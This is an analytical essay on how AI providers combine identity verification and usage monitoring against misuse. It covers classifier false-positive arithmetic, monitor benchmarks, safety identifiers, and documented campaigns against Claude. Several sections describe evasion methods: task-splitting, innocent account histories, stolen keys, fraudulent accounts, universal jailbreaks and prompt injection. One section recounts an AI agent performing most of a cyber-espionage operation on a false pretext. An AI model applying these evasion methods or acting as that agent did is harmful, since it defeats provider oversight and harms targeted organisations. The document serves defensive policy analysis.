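Responses become more disruptive to the user as the evidence of misuse gets stronger. A delay takes a few seconds of an innocent person's time, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. The warning email gives an honest customer several days to find out which employee or user caused the problem.

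The process for cybersecurity can move faster, with no seven-day grace period. On models it rates High or Critical for cyber risk, OpenAI may suspend access for seven days as soon as suspicious activity passes a threshold, and review the activity during the suspension. Customers who need access back sooner can contact support. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

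Between a warning and a ban, OpenAI can watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, withdraw only the advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or suggest that the user apply to one of its programmes for vetted professionals. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it added a more cautious mode for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model refuses most dual-use cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring systems take in more context about them. An account's history therefore affects how the model answers its next request, much as Irregular proposed when it listed user context among its four signals.

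Users can contest these decisions. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its warning emails and offers a form for people who can't open the email. Someone whose legitimate requests keep failing can send the support team the time and ID of a failed request, with a short description of the task.

### Safety identifiers

When a developer's app has thousands of users, cutting off the whole organisation over one user's misuse also cuts off everyone else. OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a code that the developer attaches to each request to show which end user it came from.

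OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code that identifies each user by hashing their name or email address. A hash function always turns the same address into the same string of characters, but nobody can run it backwards. OpenAI can therefore see that fifty suspicious requests came from one person without learning who that person is. However, someone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a code for the session instead.

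User identifiers are optional. If suspicious cyber activity passes the threshold and the developer has not provided identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. If each user has an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

OpenAI also blocks an identifier from its models completely in the case of what it calls a high-confidence policy violation. It applies restrictions of this kind to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A mistaken block is difficult to correct because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The developer could give the user a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and to OpenAI this would look the same as a banned user returning.

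The system depends on the developer's diligence. A user who signs up again with another email address gets a different hash, and a visitor who is not logged in may get a new code with every session. A dishonest developer could invent identifiers. To guard against this, OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations. Developers must also send the same identifier separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, because it does not carry over. If they forget, one person's activity appears to come from several unrelated users.

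### What human reviewers do

Reviewers judge things that classifiers handle badly, chiefly intention. OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety, which deals mainly with threats of violence, says that trained staff consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time. They then decide whether to dismiss the case as low-risk, send it for more detailed review, or conclude that the user broke the rules or may carry out violence. OpenAI refers a case to the police when the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

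OpenAI gives human reviewers a smaller role in biology and cybersecurity. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to "deeper automated review" and, in certain cases, to manual review. A manual reviewer may need to judge whether a virology protocol is routine or whether an exploit targets a live system, and few people can do both.

Reviewers also read private conversations, so providers restrict what they can see. Under the 30-day policy that Anthropic published in June 2026, none of its staff could read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's reviewers cannot see the text at all. The customer investigates the alert in its own records and decides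 whether to share anything with OpenAI. This works well for a bank with one careless employee, but when the customer is the attacker, OpenAI has to decide what to do from only a category and a severity rating.

### Why most first flags are wrong

Very few users are attackers, which limits what any classifier can achieve. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. That sounds accurate. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attackers, but it also flags 1% of 9,999,000 innocent accounts, which is about 100,000. The chance that a flagged account is malicious is

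(p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all accounts that are malicious (0.0001), r is the share of malicious accounts that the classifier catches (0.9), and f is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags (0.01). The result is about 0.009, so fewer than one flagged account in a hundred belongs to an attacker.

Suppose every flagged account then goes to a second, independent review, which keeps 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones.

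| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after the second review | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

The second review clears about 99,000 innocent accounts but also clears 180 attackers. More than half of the remaining accounts are still innocent. A third independent review of the same accuracy would leave 576 attackers and about 10 innocent accounts, so a ban at that point would nearly always be correct.

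A first flag therefore justifies a closer look but not a ban. For nine in ten bans based on the classifier alone to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 innocent accounts, a thousand times fewer than in the example. OpenAI's staged responses therefore make sense, because innocent users can easily tolerate the early ones.

The number of flagged accounts also helps explain why OpenAI automates much of its deeper review. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 100,900 by hand would take about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time employee. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would need far more time.

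The improvement from 0.9% to 42% assumes that the two reviews are independent, meaning that the second doesn't tend to make mistakes on the same accounts as the first. If both reviews flag accounts for words such as "exploit", the second will clear almost none of the honest defenders flagged by the first. A useful second review has to use new information, such as the account's history, a specialist's judgement, or what the provider knows about the user.

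### How accurate the monitors are

OpenAI reports that, in testing, the two-stage system it uses with GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard by combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. The system caught 87.7% in biology and 74.9% in cybersecurity when it checked only users' prompts, and 89.7% and 79.8% when it checked only the model's answers. Checking both evidently helps, especially in biology. OpenAI kept the same basic design for GPT-6 Astra.

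These figures measure recall, the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. Recall alone is not enough to judge a monitor, because one that flags everyone has 100% recall. The system card gives no matching false-positive rate, so the figures cannot go into the formula above. They can still be compared across the two fields. The same design missed about one in twenty hard cases in biology and about one in five in cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate work look most alike.

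The best recent test of both missed misuse and false alarms is in Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tried 17 monitor configurations on them. In one part of the test, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and a matching set of transcripts contains only harmless tasks. The monitor rates each message it checks for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers set score thresholds so that the monitor flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts, then counted how many harmful ones it caught.

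They also asked when the first flag came. They counted it as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment when the agent carried out the overall goal. These are the results for four designs, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model:

| What the monitor reads and rates | Harmful transcripts caught | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
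| The whole conversation so far, rating what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, rating the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first pass picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The top two rows support keeping earlier messages as context. A monitor that saw one message at a time missed more than 20% of the split-up tasks, while one that saw the whole conversation missed about 4%. The test did not cover tasks spread over separate conversations or accounts, where a provider would have to store the earlier parts.

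Timing was much worse, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had yet appeared. An early flag does little damage if it only adds to an account's tally, but if it ends the conversation, it can stop a user who has not yet done anything wrong.

The monitors that rated the agent's actions also flagged transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful step came up. On most of the models tested, they flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused request may be worth recording if the provider is judging the user rather than the agent, and Irregular recommends reviewing refused queries for that reason.

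Responsibility is even harder to assign in a prompt injection, an attack in which the harmful instruction arrives in an email or web page that the agent reads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor that rated the tasks as a whole scored 0.52 on these attacks, while the one that rated the agent's current action scored 0.985. But the account holder is the victim of the attack, so adding the flag to the account's record would count it against the wrong person.

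A false-positive rate of 10% is ten times the rate in the illustration above. If it held for accounts as well as transcripts, the provider with 10 million accounts would flag about a million innocent ones to catch roughly 950 attackers. Pramod and colleagues warn that their results do not show these monitors are ready to control real traffic. A single AI model wrote nearly all the agents' messages and tool results, and AI raters labelled where the harm began in the split-up tasks. The test also covers only misuse by people who are not trying to evade the monitor.

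Skilled attackers try to get around monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before release and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Universal jailbreaks are methods that get past the safeguards on many different tasks. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and live feedback on the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

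## Why the two measures are recommended together

An identity check cannot show what a user will do after passing it, and a ban achieves little if the banned user can open another account within a minute. Verification and monitoring each have a weakness that the other might repair, which is the main reason for recommending them as a pair. The full argument has four premises:

1. The content of a request often cannot settle whether it is harmful.
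2. A user's identity and history carry information about their purpose.
3. Each measure covers a gap in the other.
4. Both cost little compared with the harm they prevent and the legitimate use they preserve.

### What the content of a request leaves open

Wybitul gives the most developed argument for the first premise. Some requests are plainly harmful and most are plainly harmless, but in the grey zone the harm depends on who is asking and why. A provider that judges the question about viral surface proteins by content alone will either refuse the scientist or answer the bioterrorist.

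Existing safeguards lack a trustworthy source of context about the user. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for everyone. Safety training teaches a model to respond according to how legitimate a request seems, and external classifiers can do the same, but both approaches rely mainly on what the user types, which an attacker can make up. Making models harder to trick does little to help with grey-zone questions, because someone can ask them in plain words without using a trick.

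Wybitul's remedy is to refuse grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock them through verification. It would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and level of risk.
2. The provider decides what verification each category requires.
3. As the model produces an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. When the classifier is unsure, the system may answer but log the exchange more closely.

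In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone can access basic knowledge, but instructions for CRISPR gene editing require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An attacker who splits a forbidden task into grey-zone questions would then need a real credential, not just clever wording.

The classifier could be an ordinary output filter. A more speculative design would store each category of knowledge in its own module inside the model, and activating a module would trigger the permission check. An attacker who suppressed the module to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge stored there. Wybitul presents this design as theory that still needs testing.

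The premise is only that some requests need context beyond their content. A critic can reply that more requests can be judged by content alone than this argument allows. Linder and colleagues built a method for judging cybersecurity requests by their technical content. In biology and chemistry, the U.S. AI Safety Institute classes help with dispersing a dangerous agent as predominantly harmful, whoever asks for it. But Linder and colleagues did not consider their method sufficient, and Wybitul's framework also begins by classifying content, which can help identify the requests that need more context.

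A harder problem for Wybitul is that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also requires, so no single piece of it would look risky enough to restrict to verified users.

### How much a completed check reveals

The second premise requires only that malicious users pass verification less often than legitimate ones, even though a passport does not show what its holder intends. If this is true, passing is evidence of a legitimate purpose, and this evidence is stronger the more the two pass rates differ.

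Suppose 10,000 people ask for a dual-use capability, and 1 in 50 is malicious. Of the legitimate users, 80% pass verification, and the other 20% lack the documents or give up. The table compares a check that 10% of malicious users pass with one that 60% pass. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Legitimate users | Malicious users | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
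| Verified, if 10% of malicious users pass | 7,840 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Not verified, if 10% of malicious users pass | 1,960 | 180 | 8.4% |
| Verified, if 60% of malicious users pass | 7,840 | 120 | 1.5% |
| Not verified, if 60% of malicious users pass | 1,960 | 80 | 3.9% |

The first check is very informative because malicious users pass it one-eighth as often as legitimate users, which reduces their share among the verified to roughly one-eighth of what it was. The second check barely helps, because malicious users pass it three-quarters as often as legitimate ones. If both groups passed a check equally often, the provider would learn nothing about users' purposes from the result, even if the check required extensive paperwork.

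Which case is closer to reality depends on the attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects basic access restrictions and user verification to keep out unsophisticated actors, which is enough to manage many of the risks in biology and chemistry. A government can supply its hackers with real people and real documents, so even a 60% pass rate may be too low an estimate for them. A provider can estimate the pass rate of legitimate users from its applications, but it cannot easily estimate the rate for malicious users because it cannot count those who pass undetected.

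Even with the better check, more than nine in ten unverified users are honest. Failing or declining verification is therefore very weak evidence that someone is an attacker, though it is still a reason to withhold a risky capability.

An account's history can provide the same sort of information, and it keeps growing after the identity check. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind suggests screening the past queries of applicants for dual-use access to assess their record and how likely they are to try to undermine the safeguards.

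However, an attacker can build up an innocent history first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the project until mid-May. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. A provider that looked only at past behaviour would have had little reason to distrust them.

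Google DeepMind's response to attackers who first build an innocent account history is to watch for abrupt changes in activity, a method borrowed from finance. An attacker then spends months building a history that stops being useful once the activity changes. This works only if the provider keeps monitoring users after deciding to trust them.

### How the measures reinforce each other

Monitoring can lead to a ban, but the ban matters only if a new account is hard to get. Verification makes accounts harder to get, but without monitoring an attacker can use one account indefinitely. For misuse that takes many requests, a simple formula shows how the two combine:

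cost of sustained misuse = (requests needed ÷ requests made before a ban) × cost of a new account

The part in brackets is the number of accounts that the attacker uses up. Better monitoring brings the ban forward, so the attacker needs more accounts, and verification makes each of them more expensive. Suppose that a project needs 100,000 requests:

| | New account costs $1 | New account costs $50 |
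|---|---|---|
| Ban after 10,000 requests (10 accounts) | $10 | $500 |
| Ban after 100 requests (1,000 accounts) | $1,000 | $50,000 |

In this example, verification alone makes the project 50 times more expensive, and better monitoring alone makes it 100 times more expensive. The effects multiply, so together they make it 5,000 times more expensive. This is the best argument for adopting both measures instead of spending the whole budget on one.

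The formula leaves out what the attacker pays for the requests themselves. It also assumes that accounts are banned one at a time, but a provider that links accounts can sometimes ban hundreds at once.

The formula fails when a harm needs only a few requests. If 20 requests are enough and the ban comes after 100, the formula gives one-fifth of an account, but the attacker has to buy a whole one, so they pay $50 and finish before the ban. Making the monitor twice as fast doesn't help, because a ban after 50 requests still comes too late. Even a ban after ten requests leaves the attacker with ten answers. For such harms, the provider has to block the dangerous answer or require a credential that the attacker cannot get.

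Many serious harms probably lie between these extremes. OpenAI estimates that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needs 200 requests and loses each account after 100 must buy two accounts, for $100 in total. That will not deter a criminal who expects a large ransom. The baseline is therefore much better at stopping bulk misuse than at stopping a short, well-planned attack, unless the provider detects the attack very early.

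The same limit applies to rules that single out heavy users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's safety framework, which lists KYC screening for "users with high output needs" along with caps on the number of requests. Those rules make sense against bulk misuse, but someone who needs only 20 answers would never trigger them.

The multiplication also assumes that an attacker must overcome each measure separately. A stolen API key can defeat both at once, because it belongs to a customer who has already passed any checks and whose normal traffic helps hide the thief's. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

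### Two campaigns against Claude

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed show how the measures perform against capable opponents. One involved copying the model, and the other involved espionage.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell commercial access in China. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

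Whatever checks the accounts faced at sign-up did not keep them out. The copiers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The resellers most often got in through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, where the status an applicant claimed was evidently not hard to fake.

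Checking requests one at a time would not have exposed the copying either. A typical prompt was an ordinary request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not necessarily stand out among business customers.

Monitoring across accounts exposed the campaigns. Anthropic found tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though it counted more than 13 million exchanges in that campaign. Anthropic then strengthened both measures by tightening verification on the three exploited routes and building tools to detect coordinated accounts.

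The copying continued. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges by the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July, over nine times the February total. Alibaba began with nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but the stricter checks clearly had not made replacement accounts hard to get.

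Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping the problem completely is very hard but slowing it down is worth the effort, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. The accused companies did not answer CNBC's requests for comment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting copying by competitors as a security threat, though this does not affect what the case shows about fraudulent accounts.

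The espionage case was smaller but more directly harmful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

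The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and Anthropic's report mentions no check of this claim. Verifying their employer would have tested it directly, but a government could set up a firm that passes such a check. Evidence of permission from the organisations under attack would have been harder to fake.

The group had also divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Monitoring therefore stopped the campaign, but only after the group had entered some organisations' systems. Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and working on earlier detection.

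The difference in outcome fits the formula. Copying a model takes hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, so late detection can still deny the copier much of what it wants, while a spy may get what they want from the first successful break-in.

Both cases are known only because monitoring eventually detected them, so they do not show how many campaigns it missed. There is also no similar provider without the two measures to use as a comparison.

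### Attackers who can use open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it without showing ID or having their requests monitored. One objection to the whole approach is therefore that the baseline burdens honest customers, while determined attackers switch to a model that no provider controls.

Some attackers have other options that a ban cannot take away. Anthropic describes a China-based military researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. A Yemen-based group that used Claude for missile guidance had built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned it.

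Yet the researcher kept using Claude despite having a private model. The AI developers' behaviour is stronger evidence of Claude's advantage. Moonshot and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, but Anthropic found that both secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A company is unlikely to go to such trouble if its own model would do just as well. Losing access to a leading closed model therefore matters for some work, and an attacker who has to use a weaker one may achieve less.

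This advantage may not last. Distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, and Anthropic expects distilled models to lack the safeguards of the originals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a developer can do very little to withdraw a model once its parameters are widely available.

The objection therefore holds for some capabilities but not others. The institute's draft concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. By that standard, a provider gains little safety by requiring a passport for help that a free model gives equally well, and more by requiring one for abilities that only the leading closed models have. The provider would need to revise its list of abilities that require one as open-weight models improve.

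Monitoring can be useful even when attackers have alternatives, because those who keep using the service leave evidence. Anthropic learned about the missile group's failed test of a guided rocket because the group's members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. A provider that drives every suspicious user away loses this information.

### What the measures cost and save

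The expense of identity checks is their smallest drawback. At Wybitul's figure of under $2 per user, checking all 10,000 people in the earlier example would cost less than $20,000. The larger drawback is that the checks prevent some legitimate work, and how much they prevent depends on what the provider did before introducing them.

If the provider used to refuse everyone, the better check gives access to 7,840 legitimate users and 20 malicious ones, a ratio of 392 to 1. With the weaker check, the ratio is still 65 to 1. If the provider used to allow everyone, the better check turns away 1,960 legitimate users to stop 180 malicious ones, or about 11 legitimate users for each malicious user stopped. The weaker check turns away about 25 legitimate users for each malicious user stopped.

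The premise is easy to defend in the first situation, provided that the few attackers who get through cannot do exceptional harm. In the second, it depends on how much harm the excluded attackers would have done. If losing access costs each legitimate user $100, the better check costs $216,000 in total, including $20,000 for the checks themselves, or $1,200 for each attacker stopped. The weaker check costs $2,700 for each attacker stopped. One serious ransomware attack can do far more damage than either amount. But many malicious users would have achieved nothing, and others will get the same help elsewhere, so the average harm prevented could be well below the damage from a successful attack.

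Providers can reduce the burden of verification by checking fewer requests. Using a million anonymised Claude conversations, Wybitul estimates that even a deliberately crude system requiring verification for everything to do with pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Wybitul compares this with the roughly 0.5% that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an existing safety filter, wrongly refuse.

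The estimate is a share of queries, and the share of users affected by verification is probably well above 0.85%. If someone sent 100 queries, each with an independent 0.85% chance of touching on pathogens, they would have a 57% chance of meeting the check at least once. Real queries are not independent, since a virologist sends many about pathogens and most people send few, so the true share of affected users must be lower than 57%. The 0.85% figure also leaves out cybersecurity and every other dual-use field. Wybitul suggests partial rollouts, in which a provider tries the system on some users and measures the disruption before extending it.

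An average also hides how much the burden varies between users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, these users lost access they already had because they complied with the check, which is a much greater burden than spending a few minutes with a camera.

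### The banking precedent

Supporters of using both measures often point to banks, which have long had to verify customers and monitor their activity. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, US law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's identity. The bank also compares names with lists of known or suspected terrorists, investigates higher-risk customers more closely and reports anomalies to the authorities. Warning signs include unexpected volume, a change of ownership and connections from high-risk countries.

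The two duties support each other, and the same is true in AI. A payment of $50,000 is normal for a building firm but unusual for a student. Likewise, a provider can interpret a request for attack code better if it knows whether the account belongs to a security company.

Banking also shows how people respond to monitoring. US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. Lawmakers then made this splitting a crime. Attackers similarly break harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests, and Google DeepMind proposes that providers penalise attempts to evade monitoring. But the most a provider can do is close an account, which is a lighter penalty than the prison sentence a court can impose. A bank can also add two payments of $6,000 and see that they exceed $10,000, but a provider has no comparable way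 to tell whether two programming questions amount to an attack.

The comparison with banks is even weaker on competition, because an AI user who dislikes a provider's questions can download an open-weight model instead. A bank customer cannot easily find a lawful bank that does not ask such questions, since every bank in a country has to follow the same rules.

The banking precedent shows that large companies can run customer checks and monitoring together for a very large number of people. But Google DeepMind's paper gives no figures for what the banking rules cost or how much crime they prevent, so the precedent does not show that the benefits exceed the costs in banking, let alone in AI.

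The DNA synthesis industry may be a closer match. Most leading companies compare orders with lists of dangerous pathogen sequences and review near matches by hand. US guidance also recommends verifying that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. Like an AI provider, a synthesis company has to judge both the product and the person asking for it. The synthesis company has an easier task, though, because it can check orders against specific sequences, and no equally precise list exists for dangerous answers.

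### Other bodies that recommend the pair

The U.S. AI Safety Institute comes closest to Irregular's wording. In the part of its draft on chemical and biological misuse, it suggests controls for three kinds of capability:

| Capability | Example | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing scientific literature | Basic identity verification and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Also proof of institutional affiliation, with closer monitoring |
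| Predominantly harmful | Help with dispersing a dangerous agent | Highly restricted access, continuous monitoring and strong security |

Both measures become stricter as the danger rises, and the draft treats neither as a substitute for the other. Irregular proposes the pair as a starting point for an organisation's whole policy, while the institute matches its basic version to the least dangerous of the three groups.

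Google DeepMind suggests that applicants for dual-use access state their intended use, and that the provider then monitor whether their queries match it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends KYC to keep AI open to scientists without giving everyone the same access. Providers could then withdraw access from users who try to get around the safeguards, but only if they notice the attempt.

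These recommendations rest on similar reasoning and comparisons with banking and biology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be. Google DeepMind itself describes access control in AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion from its own records. Its staff examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic concluded that "the necessary ingredients" for safe access to such capabilities are signals about the account and its institution, to verify that the user is legitimate, and enough data retention to identify misuse. Yet it gave up its 30-day retention requirement when business customers objected, so even a provider that considers both measures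 necessary may be unable to persuade its customers to accept them.

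## Running the checks without obstructing ordinary work

Irregular says that the baseline should not impede "core business operations", but does not say whose operations or what counts as impeding them. Three groups can lose out. The provider pays for the checks and may lose customers who dislike them. Business customers build products on the model, or use it for work that they owe to clients and regulators. Individual users want an answer to a question. The obstruction takes five main forms:

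| Obstruction | Who bears most of it | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Users waiting for an answer or an identity check | Checking only when someone asks for a risky capability; analysing records in the background |
| Refusal | Users with legitimate dual-use work, and businesses whose products fail for them | Better classifiers; a route to verified access |
| Lost confidentiality | Businesses with duties to clients or patients; individuals who confide in a chatbot | Keeping records with the customer; restricting who can read them |
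| Wrongful suspension | Anyone whose work depends on the account | Acting on the smallest unit; warning first; offering an appeal |
| Staff cost | The provider's reviewers or the customer's security team | Automated review; fewer false flags |

Some of these remedies conflict. For example, if the provider stores a customer's records where it cannot read them, the customer gains confidentiality, but the provider can no longer check a suspension against what the customer wrote.

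### Design choices that limit the burden

A provider can reserve a check for people who want a risky capability. In 2026, Anthropic did this with a rule that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule applies only to models that Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists as having substantially more advanced abilities that create elevated risk if misused. Other Claude models stayed under their existing terms. By November the list had six entries, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

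A rule that depends on the model and not on the request is a crude way to single out risk. An accountant who uses Fable 5.2 for spreadsheets falls under the same rule as someone who uses it to look for software vulnerabilities. The problem grows as people come to use the most capable models for everything. A trigger based on the request would affect fewer people, but the provider would have to trust its classifier to recognise risky requests.

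Analysing stored records in the background does not delay responses, but it happens after the user has the answer. Anthropic therefore also runs real-time classifiers on all traffic, including traffic from customers whose data it does not keep.

Acting on the smallest possible unit limits how many people a decision affects. OpenAI's safety identifiers let it suspend one user of an app instead of the whole organisation. Anthropic applies the same idea to data retention by letting customers divide their accounts into workspaces, each with its own keys and settings. Its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how an administrator switches on 30-day retention for one workspace. The change covers only new requests, and the other workspaces keep zero data retention. A law firm could use Fable 5.2 in one workspace to research published judgments and keep its clients' papers in another,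 with an older model. The firm would have to make sure that nobody pasted clients' papers into the research workspace.

Warnings help honest customers most, but OpenAI's usual seven-day grace period also gives attackers that time. This is a good reason for OpenAI to omit the grace period for suspicious cyber activity on its most capable models.

Refusals are harder to reduce by procedure alone, since either the classifier has to improve or the rules have to change. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change. Anthropic now lets users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them, so some requests that used to count as violations are now allowed. Defenders benefit either way, but the 60% does not measure how much better the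 classifier has become at telling good requests from bad ones.

### The retention dispute of 2026

Confidentiality caused the largest conflict. Many regulated businesses had zero data retention agreements when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To use the new model, they had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic applied the rule on every platform that offered the model, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

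Anthropic's reason was that the most serious misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers had stolen business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a more elaborate case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

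These examples support keeping records for some time, but they don't show that it has to be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". The company also did not show that it had to hold the records itself, and this became the main point of dispute.

Many business customers accepted the security argument but still could not comply. If a bank lets another company store sensitive data, it may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Human review created a separate problem, because rules restrict who may read a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's non-public financial information or a drug company's safety reports, and those rules would usually exclude an Anthropic reviewer. According to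 CX Today, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models because of the requirement.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science advisory council, and the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir were among those who then publicly raised concerns, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026). Anthropic had expected resistance, and predicted in a company report that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

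On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that would look for patterns across conversations without giving its staff access to the text. Anthropic required data logs, but the two companies agreed about much of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it needed some context over time to detect risks. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a system comparable to OpenAI's.

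Anthropic retreated less than many headlines suggested. The 30-day rule remains the default for every model on its list, including those released in November. Until the new permanent system is ready for them, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement, such as in response to misuse. Under that permanent system, customers still have to store 30 days of prompts and answers, but in their own cloud accounts.

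### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, works as follows for a customer with zero data retention:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, and the prompts and answers stay there.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together, looking for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards or coordination between accounts.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
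4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to restrict the account.
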